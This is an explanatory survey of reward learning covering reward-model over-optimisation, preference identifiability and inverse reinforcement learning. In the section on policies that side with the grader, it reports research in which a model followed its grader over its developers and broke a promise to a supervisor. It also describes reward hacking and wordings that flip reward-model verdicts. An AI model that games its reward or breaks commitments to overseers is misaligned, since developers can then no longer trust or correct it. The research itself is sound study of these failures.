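A reward model's agreement with held-out comparisons also poorly predicts how a policy trained against it will perform. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that produce written judgements and have similar scores on three standard benchmarks. The policy trained with one kept improving on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks, while the policy trained with the other collapsed even though its reward rose steadily throughout.

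*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) looks for the same problem across many reward models. It ranks the models by their benchmark scores and by the results they produce, then measures the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Two existing datasets, adapted to test personal preferences, had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The new benchmark's correlations were higher, but still only 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning.

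### Why the score can rise while quality falls

A reward model can rank most answers correctly and still lead a policy astray, because optimisation favours whatever the model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers, simplified slightly here. The reference model gives the first two 49 per cent of the time each and the third 2 per cent of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the quality, plus a bonus of 0.4 for some irrelevant feature that only the third answer has. The rewards are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would look good in most tests. Applying the formula for π* gives:

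| Penalty weight η | Share of the third answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first the policy mostly replaces the second answer with the first, and quality improves. As the penalty weakens further, the policy gives the rare answer with the bonus more often. The learned reward rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to detect this shift, which is called *over-optimisation*.

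Not every error has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so selecting by its score does no harm. Random noise is also often fairly mild. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of true reward on average, so true reward rises more slowly than the score but does not fall. It falls only with worse errors, such as those concentrated in unusual answers.

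Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

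best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

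Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The logarithm comes from a simple fact about selection. The best of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only 3.9. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, which limits how good the best known answer can be. If the law held exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would bring only 40 per cent more improvement. Letting K grow far beyond log M would bring nothing except a risk of over-optimisation.

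When the labels had no noise, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold score. A plain log M fitted almost as well in several tests, so the evidence supports very slow growth more strongly than it supports the square root.

Over-optimisation also appears in newer training methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies policies rewarded using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score being optimised kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement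 learning fits DPO too.

The usual remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that this slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. In Gao's and Aouad's experiments, the gold model, which stood in for people's preferences, never changed, so changing preferences cannot explain the decline. Outside the laboratory there is no gold model, and users' growing dissatisfaction could come from over-optimisation or from a change in what they want.

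### Verdicts that flip with the wording

The preferences a reward model encodes can also appear to change when neither the policy nor people's preferences have changed. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines instability as a model ranking two answers correctly, then reversing the ranking when someone rewords them in a way that keeps their content and would not change a person's preference.

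In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The reward model correctly prefers a reply that suggests deep breathing over one that expresses happiness that the user enjoys drinking. When both replies are paraphrased, it prefers the second. To find such cases, the researchers identified the words that most influenced the score, had a language model replace them with similar ones, and repeated this until the reward model's preference reversed. They also added a stock phrase to each answer. The reward model preferred a wrong date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence when that answer included an assurance that it was helpful and safe and the correct answer included a warning that it might be misleading.

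The paraphrases are the fairer test, since a warning could reasonably put a person off too. The experiments covered four reward models, including two with top results on a standard benchmark and one chosen because its training data had been deliberately poisoned. The researchers searched for failures, so the results show that flips are possible but not how often ordinary rewording causes one.

The researchers trained a small correction to the score, based on patterns that the rewording activated inside the reward model. On the harmlessness preference data, the correction restored the right result in 81 to 100 per cent of cases with added phrases, but in only 20 to 65 per cent of paraphrased cases. A reversed score is therefore weak evidence that someone's preferences have changed over time if the wording has changed too.

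### Policies that side with the grader

Even when a grader gives the right scores, the policy may have learned either to do what its developers intend or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader or its developer. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards one style of code and the developer's leadership prefers another. The other set swaps these preferences. If the model follows the grader, each copy will write code in the style its documents say the grader rewards.

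The researchers applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader more at later stages, whether the documents set the grader against users, the company's leadership or a fictional EU law. Its behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

They then tested a case with higher stakes than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, but 9 per cent of the time when they said the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

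Højmark and colleagues caution that they studied only one training run, tested it mostly on short programming tasks, and found a weak or uncertain trend on some of them. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The comparison between early and late versions is still fairly strong evidence, because both were trained on the same documents.

The result matters for objectives that change. A policy that follows its grader will adapt readily when developers update the grader, which will look like success. But if people's wishes change and the grader does not, the policy will keep following the grader, even if it has enough information to detect the change.

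### Comparisons and demonstrations as evidence

Comparisons are usually cheaper than demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for the same experiment. A demonstration requires someone who can do the task, and there may be no such person for a robot with many joints and an unfamiliar body. But a choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information, so 5,500 comparisons carry at most 688 bytes, about the size of a paragraph of plain text. Comparisons also depend on the policy producing behaviour worth comparing, while an expert can demonstrate behaviour that the policy would never have found.

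Learning from comparisons and learning from demonstrations both normally rely on the Boltzmann formula, but it can fail for different reasons. For comparisons, the formula assumes that the person can see what matters in the two options, which is false if the clip is too short or if she judges an answer about tax law by how confident it sounds. For demonstrations, it assumes that she came close to the best she could have done, so an awkward movement caused by a stiff joystick looks like a preference for awkward movements.

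Developers often train on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) argue in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that training on comparisons may erase what the program learned from demonstrations. Their method fits one reward function to all the feedback at once. It treats each demonstration as preferred to what the program has done so far, which avoids comparing it with every possible behaviour. With limited feedback, the method beat the two-stage approach by a wide margin, and mixing types of feedback often helped. However, Brown and colleagues generated the preferences by computer from the same formula that their method assumes, so the experiments do not show how well it works with real people's preferences.

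Comparisons are also useful when the objective may be changing, because researchers can show the same person exactly the same pair months later. Keswani and colleagues did this over days with their kidney patients. A second demonstration rarely takes place in the same circumstances as the first.

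## What unlimited data still cannot reveal about a fixed reward

A learner that has seen only a few choices may infer the wrong reward, and more data will often correct the error. But if two reward functions lead a person to behave in exactly the same way, no amount of data about her behaviour can show which one is hers.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by treating a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to the data it would produce with unlimited sampling. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes f(R*), and every reward R for which f(R) = f(R*) fits the data equally well. The true reward is *partially identifiable* if more than one reward satisfies this condition.

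This ambiguity is often harmless. A developer who only wants the best policy can use any reward in the set if they all have the same best policy, but a psychologist who wants to know why an animal behaves as it does needs a smaller set.

### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

The simplest change is *positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A learner can never detect it from optimal behaviour, and can detect it from Boltzmann-rational behaviour only if the learner already knows β.

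*Potential shaping* is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent's reward increases by the discounted potential of the state it enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves. Terminal states, where the task ends, have potential 0.

A traveller goes from A to B and then from B to the goal, with γ = 0.9. If B has potential 10 and all other states have potential 0, the potential adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward for the first step and 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 to the reward for the second. The second step is discounted by 0.9, so the additions total 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If the original rewards were 2 and 5, the new ones are 11 and −5, and both pairs have a discounted total of 6.5. The additions also total 0 if the traveller waits at B. Each step of waiting adds 0.9 × 10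 − 10 = −1, so with one such step the total is 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0.

The same cancellation happens on every path. After n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the only terms left are γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). For a path that ends at the goal or never ends, this reduces to −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the traveller does, so her choices do not change. A learner watching her cannot tell whether she enjoys arriving at B and dislikes leaving it, or is indifferent to B.

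*Redistribution over next states* applies when an action has more than one possible outcome. Say a woman goes fishing and catches something half the time. A reward of 4 for a catch and 0 for an empty net averages 2. So does a reward of 2 for either outcome, and so does −96 for a catch and 100 for an empty net. Her decision to go fishing depends only on the average, so it is consistent with all three reward functions. Redistribution also allows any reward for outcomes that never happen.

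### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward each common kind of data cannot reveal. The table gives their main results for unlimited data and a known environment. A *fragment* is a stretch of behaviour of any length.

| Data | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
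| A Boltzmann-rational policy with known β | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of any two fragments | Only the rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and the rewards of transitions nobody can reach | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of any two fragments | The rewards of impossible transitions, and at least positive scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and their zero point | Not always |

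An optimal policy narrows down the reward less than the other kind of policy does, because it doesn't show how much worse the non-optimal actions are. We can pick any value for each state, then choose rewards so that the optimal actions achieve that value and the others fall short by any amount. This also assumes that the expert takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Otherwise, an action she never takes might be just as good as the ones she does take, and a reward of zero everywhere fits again.

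By contrast, how often a Boltzmann-rational person makes a mistake shows how bad that mistake is. With a maximum-causal-entropy policy, the learner is unable to rule out exactly the same changes to the reward. If the learner sees sampled trajectories instead of the policy itself, it also cannot learn the rewards in unreachable states.

Noisy comparisons of fragments can determine everything that matters. A person could in principle compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose reward is 0. If she prefers the transition with probability P, its reward is

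R = (1/β)·log(P / (1 − P))

But people don't compare one step with nothing in ordinary labelling tasks. The calculation also requires their errors to follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise would not provide this information.

A labeller who never makes mistakes provides less information than one who sometimes does. Suppose she ranks a holiday in Rome above one in Leeds, and Leeds above staying at home. Her ranking is the same whether Leeds is nearly as good as Rome or barely better than home, so it doesn't show whether she would choose Leeds for certain over a coin flip between Rome and home. Asking her to compare such gambles would settle this. The only remaining ambiguities would be the reward's positive scaling, its values on unreachable transitions, and the potential shaping allowed for complete trajectories.

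Reward models for chatbots usually learn from comparisons of complete answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing in the data, even if the constant differs between prompts. The comparisons also don't determine how an answer's reward is divided among its words. Neither ambiguity affects which answer to a given prompt scores highest.

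### When the environment changes

The last column of the table assumes that the developer uses the reward in the same setting where the learner inferred it. But Arora and Doshi argued for inferring a reward, instead of copying a policy, on the grounds that rewards transfer better to new situations.

Positive scaling is harmless in any environment if the system serves one person, but it matters if the system adds up several people's rewards, because doubling one person's rewards would double her influence.

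Potential shaping is harmless when only the transitions change, because the potentials cancel along every path, but it causes problems when the discount factor changes. A planner with γ = 0.8 would value the additions from the example at 9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1, and one with γ = 0.99 would value them at −0.9. The potential can be any size. If B had a potential of 10,000, these values would be 1,000 and −900, which could outweigh everything the traveller cares about.

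Redistribution can change the expected reward when the transitions change. If the woman moves to a better lake and catches something 60 per cent of the time, the three rewards that all averaged 2 now average 2.4, 2 and −17.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed, however slightly, and any expected reward in the new environment, some reward function that fits the old data will produce that expected reward.

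Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. They prove that rewards that fit the same behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart after any change in the transitions, however small. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless no action ever affects what happens next.

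These are worst cases. A prior that favours small rewards, like those used in Bayesian IRL, would make a reward of −96 for catching a fish very unlikely. Another precaution is to let the reward depend only on the state and action, which rules out redistribution. But the learner then gives the fishing trip a reward of 2 at either lake, which is wrong if the woman wants fish.

### Goals and mistakes

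So far the learner has known how a person turns her reward into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner includes all her skill, biases and lapses. A learner that knows her policy π perfectly must still find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

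Every possible reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy π, because one can always define a planner that returns π whatever the reward is. Suppose a man loses to his daughter at chess every Sunday. He may be trying to win and playing badly, or he may be losing on purpose. Watching him play other games would not show which, because a planner can also specify what he does in those. Whatever policy a machine followed to help him, some reward that fits his behaviour would make its loss of reward at least half the greatest possible loss.

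The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying a planner to a reward takes very little code, so no pair that produces π can be much simpler than π itself. They then construct three pairs that are barely more complex than π:

1. A planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere.
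2. A planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
3. A planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

The simplest explanations of the chess player's behavior include three useless ones: that he has no goals, that he achieves his goals perfectly, and that he fails at them completely.

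Even if the learner can exclude these three, simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite. Any pair (p, R), including the correct one, has a counterpart that combines −R with a planner that reverses the sign of the reward before applying p. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs produce the same policy, and the counterpart's program is only slightly longer.

The argument also depends on the correct pair being considerably more complex than the three useless ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They observe that a realistic planner would have to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and a person may change her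 mind. Separating goals from mistakes therefore seems to require information that the behaviour does not contain.

The measure of complexity also has a weakness. It depends on the programming language, so one could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character. But the argument from opposite signs requires only a language in which minus signs add little to a program's length, and it doesn't rely on any conjecture about human biases.

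### Assumptions, extra feedback and extra environments

Armstrong and Mindermann still see some hope for inference. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that did not come from observation alone. A machine needs similar assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative* because they include a view of what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

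The Boltzmann formula is an assumption of this kind. It excludes the planner that reverses every sign, because it requires better actions to be more likely. But a learner that uses it can still mistake a consistent bias for a preference. Researchers can instead build known biases into the planner, or try to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps in 2019, and met significant practical difficulties.

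A second approach is to collect several kinds of feedback. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources are more informative together than either alone if each detects some change to the reward function that the other misses. For example, the long-run values of a person's actions rule out potential shaping but not redistribution, while the exact total reward of each trajectory rules out redistribution but not all potential shaping. But most practical sources from the same environment miss similar changes.

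Extra feedback doesn't remove the need for a planner either. If the chess player says that he wants to win, the learner must still assume that people tend to say what they want. This is usually safer than assuming that they play chess well, so there is good reason to ask him. But someone who always said the opposite of what he wanted would mislead the learner, however many questions he answered.

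The third reply is to observe behaviour in more than one environment, or under more than one discount factor. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that follows the maximum-causal-entropy policy, with a reward that depends on the state and action. At temperature 1, one can choose any number v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward then produces the observed policy with v as its soft value:

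r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

A problem with n states and k actions has nk unknown rewards. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so n degrees of freedom in the reward remain undetermined.

Data from a second agent with the same reward can determine these numbers. Each agent has its own version of the equation, with its own v, but r must be the same in both, which gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues call the two problems *value-distinguishing* if these equations leave no ambiguity in the reward beyond a constant. The two policies then either determine the reward up to a constant or show that no single reward fits both.

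Suppose the cat choosing between the windowsill and the floor gets a reward of 1 for staying on the sill and 0 for each of the other three choices. With γ = 0, it cares only about the next minute. It stays on the sill 73 per cent of the time and is equally likely to stay on the floor or leave it. It would behave the same way if both choices on the floor had a reward of 5, because it never compares the two places. With γ = 0.9, the cat does compare them, so it leaves the floor more than half the time if the rewards there are 0 and less than half the time if they are 5.

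Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one that a computer can check. They write the equations for two agents as a matrix with 2n columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has *rank* 2n − 1, meaning that it contains 2n − 1 independent equations. If the agents differ only in their discount factors, a simpler test is to subtract each of the other actions' transition matrices from that of one chosen action, stack the results, and check that the rank is n − 1. This means the actions must differ enough in where they lead. The cat example passes because staying and moving lead to different places.

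Two environments can also fail this test. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* describes the failure in terms of potentials.

This 2022 paper concludes that the policies from two environments cannot determine which reward is the true one if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another potential in the second can give the same new reward.

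Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward in an environment that contains an *exogenous* variable, one that evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. For a gardener, rain is such a variable. She decides when to water and plant, but her choices don't affect the weather, so they cannot show how much she likes rainy days for their own sake. This hardly matters for planning a garden, but it would matter for a machine that could control the rain.

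A reward is easier to identify when it is described by a few known features, because fewer numbers are unknown. Measurement errors can still make the result inaccurate. If the two cats had discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, an error in the logarithm of one measured frequency could cause an error about eighty times as large in the difference between two rewards. Rolland and colleagues also warn that the rank test can mislead when the transition probabilities are estimated.

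All these results require the agents to share one reward and the learner to know their discount factors, temperature and transitions. If both policies come from one person at different times, her reward must have stayed the same in between. If the reward can vary with time, the learner has a separate unknown value to infer for every state at every step. The results also assume that the planner is known, so they do not resolve the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann. If a cat sought out whatever it disliked, it would do so at both discount factors, and the learner would confidently infer a reward with the wrong sign.

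### Small errors in the model of choice

Some assumption about the planner is unavoidable, and Skalse and Abate show that the accuracy it needs depends on what the developer wants to learn. If the developer needs only the best policy, a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour still works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the developer needs the correct ranking of all policies, the only error this learner tolerates is a wrong value of β. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no such tolerance in either case.

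Errors about the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose a woman is indifferent between doing nothing and a deal that gives her a reward of 90 now and a penalty of 100 one step later, because the two cancel at her discount factor of γ = 0.9. A learner that knows about the reward but assumes γ = 0.95 would infer a penalty of 94.7, which is only about 5 per cent too low. But a planner that used this estimate with her real discount factor would value the deal at 4.7 instead of 0, and would choose it over an alternative worth 3 that she would much prefer. The error grows in proportion to the stakes.

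Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error in γ or in the transition probabilities can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, on their scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards at that distance are almost unrelated. The sensitivity to γ is a problem because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to work out afterwards which value an agent used.

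Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, a tiny change in the observed policy can lead to the largest possible error in the inferred reward. This is less serious than it sounds because the proof relies on rewards close to zero. Someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time, so a small measurement error can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such faint preferences are unlikely and suggest excluding them.

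Their theorems establish what can happen but not how often. They cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human choice caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. Improving the model is therefore still worthwhile, even though no proof guarantees that a slightly wrong model gives only a slightly wrong reward.

### Choosing from the rewards that remain

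A developer can also accept that many rewards fit and plan for the worst of them. Most methods pick one reward from the set more or less arbitrarily and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the option x that solves

minimise over x: the maximum of loss(R, x) over all rewards R that fit the feedback

Here x can be a policy, a prediction or a reward function. The calculation also gives the worst-case loss, so the developer can see whether the feedback is good enough for the purpose. Averaging over rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, deals with the same uncertainty but needs a prior probability for every reward.

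When x is a reward function, the best choice may be one that does not fit the feedback, because it lies in the middle of those that do. Similarly, if a fare is either £2 or £10, a guess of £6 will be wrong by £4, but a guess of £2 or £10 could be wrong by £8.

Lazzati and Metelli built an algorithm to estimate how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the lowest and highest values possible under the rewards that fit the person's feedback, and returns the midpoint. They tested it on a simulated three-lane road, where a simulated person valued passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left, using one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The true value was 0.39.

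The rewards consistent with this feedback gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas the answer from an arbitrary reward in the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the feedback had not established which policy she preferred. An ordinary method would have returned a single number without showing this uncertainty.

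The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set. Lazzati and Metelli allow for a demonstrator who falls short of the best policy by a known amount, but their algorithm treats every comparison as certain. The man who switched from salad to burgers between January and June gave two conflicting comparisons, and only rewards that score the two meals equally satisfy both. His actual reward in either month is outside the set, so the worst-case bound doesn't cover it.

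## Telling a changed objective from other causes of changed behaviour

If no single reward fits a person's choices in both January and June, a learner can fit a separate reward to each month. This removes the conflict but makes the reward more ambiguous, because almost any change in behaviour can now be explained by a change in what the person wants.

### A separate reward for every step

Suppose a task lasts T steps and the reward r_t may differ at each step t. At temperature 1, the equation that Cao and colleagues gave for a constant reward then holds for each step separately:

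r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ·E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

The soft value ν can now be any number in every state at every step, and each choice of ν gives one sequence of rewards that explains the policy perfectly. The only restriction is at the end, where *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) sets ν_T to 0 because nothing follows the last step.

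If the reward can change at every step, a task with T steps, n states and k actions has Tnk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only Tn(k − 1) independent probabilities, so Tn dimensions of the reward stay free. If the reward is constant and the task never ends, only n stay free. For example, if a cat chooses every minute between a sunny windowsill and the floor, knowing its policy perfectly for an hour still leaves 120 of the reward's 240 dimensions free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where, except in situations that never arise, rewards that fit the same policy differ only by potential shaping, with a separate potential for each step.

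The easiest choice is to set ν = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward equal to log π_t. This treats the agent as if it never looked ahead, and attributes every change in its behaviour to a change in its objective.

### A fixed reward with a deadline

The cat shows how misleading that can be. Let it receive a reward of 1 for each minute it chooses to stay on the sill and 0 for anything else, with γ = 1, and suppose its owner will carry it off to the vet in three minutes. Working backwards through the soft equations gives:

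| Minutes left | Moves from floor to sill | Stays on sill |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 85% |
| 2 | 65% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% |

The reward never changes. With one minute left, the cat gains nothing by moving to the sill, because it would arrive just as the owner picks it up. An observer who set ν to 0 would infer that the reward for moving, compared with staying on the floor, had fallen from 0.75 to 0.62 to 0, and would conclude that the cat was losing interest in the sun.

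A changing policy therefore does not prove a changing reward. But the hypothesis that one constant reward explains a given interval can be tested and found false. If r_t is the same at every step, there are Tnk equations in nk unknown rewards and Tn unknown values of ν. For the cat's three minutes, that gives 12 equations in 10 unknowns. The equations are linear, so a computer can check directly whether they have a solution.

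The table passes this check, but the same three rows in reverse order do not. The change in the cat's moves between the first minute and the second would require the advantage of being on the sill to grow by 0.62 over the next minute. Under a constant reward, the frequencies allow it to grow by only 0.02, and no choice of ν removes the difference.

When a reward that stays the same over time does fit the behaviour, the deadline can help to identify it. Cao and colleagues proved that a policy that changes as time runs out determines such a reward up to an added constant if the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps and its possible plans differ enough in how they divide time among the states. The observer must also know what the final state is worth. Two minutes of the cat's behaviour meet both conditions, since the cat can stay where it is or reach the only other place in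 one move.

Passing the check does not show that the reward is constant, because any behaviour that fits a constant reward also fits many changing ones. Failing it rules out a constant reward only under the observer's assumptions about states, transitions, discounting and the model of choice. Even if the reward is constant, frequencies from a small sample will rarely satisfy the equations exactly. In most of the rival explanations below, one of the observer's assumptions is wrong.

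### People who are still learning

Someone who doesn't yet know which films she likes will try several genres before settling on thrillers. Her viewing changes even though her taste may have stayed the same. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated demonstrators who learn their preferences this way and compared them with stationary demonstrators, who were Boltzmann-rational from the start.

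In a small example, one action usually leads to an apple and another to a banana, and an observer wants to know which fruit the demonstrator prefers. If both actions instead have the same odds of producing each fruit, a stationary demonstrator has no reason to favour either action, so her choices don't reveal her preference. A learner who doesn't know the odds will tend to repeat an action that brought the fruit she likes and avoid one that didn't, so an observer who sees the outcome can infer her preference from her next choice.

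Giles and Chan then built a problem with four candidate rewards that all produce the same stationary behaviour. Over 500 attempts, the stationary demonstrators gave no information about which reward was the true one, while the learners with more reliable choices gave enough for the observer to become almost certain of it. On a five-by-five grid, however, learners could be more informative than stationary demonstrators when both chose erratically, but less informative when both chose reliably. In small random environments, each attempt by a learner revealed less than one by a stationary demonstrator, but the learner's attempts together revealed more, because the learner in effect compared many courses of action while the stationary demonstrator kept repeating one.

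These gains depend on the observer knowing that the demonstrator is learning. The grid had 25 possible rewards, so the true one started with a probability of 4 per cent. An observer who assumed stationary behaviour had barely raised that probability after watching a learner make 181 attempts. The earliest attempts misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did much less harm. For a learner in the middle of the range of rules tested, the probability of the true reward reached at least 20 per cent under most of the wrong rules. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the experiments do not show whether these rules describe how people learn.

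How much an observer can infer also depends on how a person explores. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies someone who repeatedly picks from a set of options with unknown average payoffs between 0 and 1. For two common strategies, the time she takes to give up on an option indicates how far it falls short of the best. If she tries an option N times on average, there are cases where any estimate of its payoff will be off by at least 1/(16√N) on average, so halving this minimum error takes four times as many tries. A person who quickly finds the best option leaves less evidence about the others.

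Some exploration gives almost no evidence of how much better one option is than another. If someone tries options at random for a fixed period and then sticks with the best one, their choices never show how much better it was. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, for learners with *no regret*, whose average shortfall against the best action shrinks to zero. For example, a woman who orders the same soup from her first visit to a restaurant has no regret if the soup is far better than everything else, but she also has no regret if all the dishes are equally good. An observer can predict her order but can't tell which is the case.

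The result is better for a learner who chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates that approach the true reward. If the observer infers the reward from the logarithm of how often the learner has chosen each action, the average error shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly Boltzmann behaviour would require perfect knowledge of the rewards, which is a lot to expect of a person with limited reasoning.

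Another approach infers the reward from the direction in which the policy changes. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the learner adjusts her policy in small steps, each in the direction that most increases her expected reward. The observer looks for the reward weights that best predict those steps. An earlier method by Jacq and colleagues assumed that each policy was better than the last. Ramponi and colleagues point out that people make mistakes and get temporarily worse as they learn, and their method is less sensitive to such setbacks.

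In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) keep the assumption of small steps but replace the weighted features with a neural network. They have too few attempts from any one moment to estimate the policy then, so they bundle neighbouring attempts. Small bundles give noisy estimates, but large ones mix different policies.

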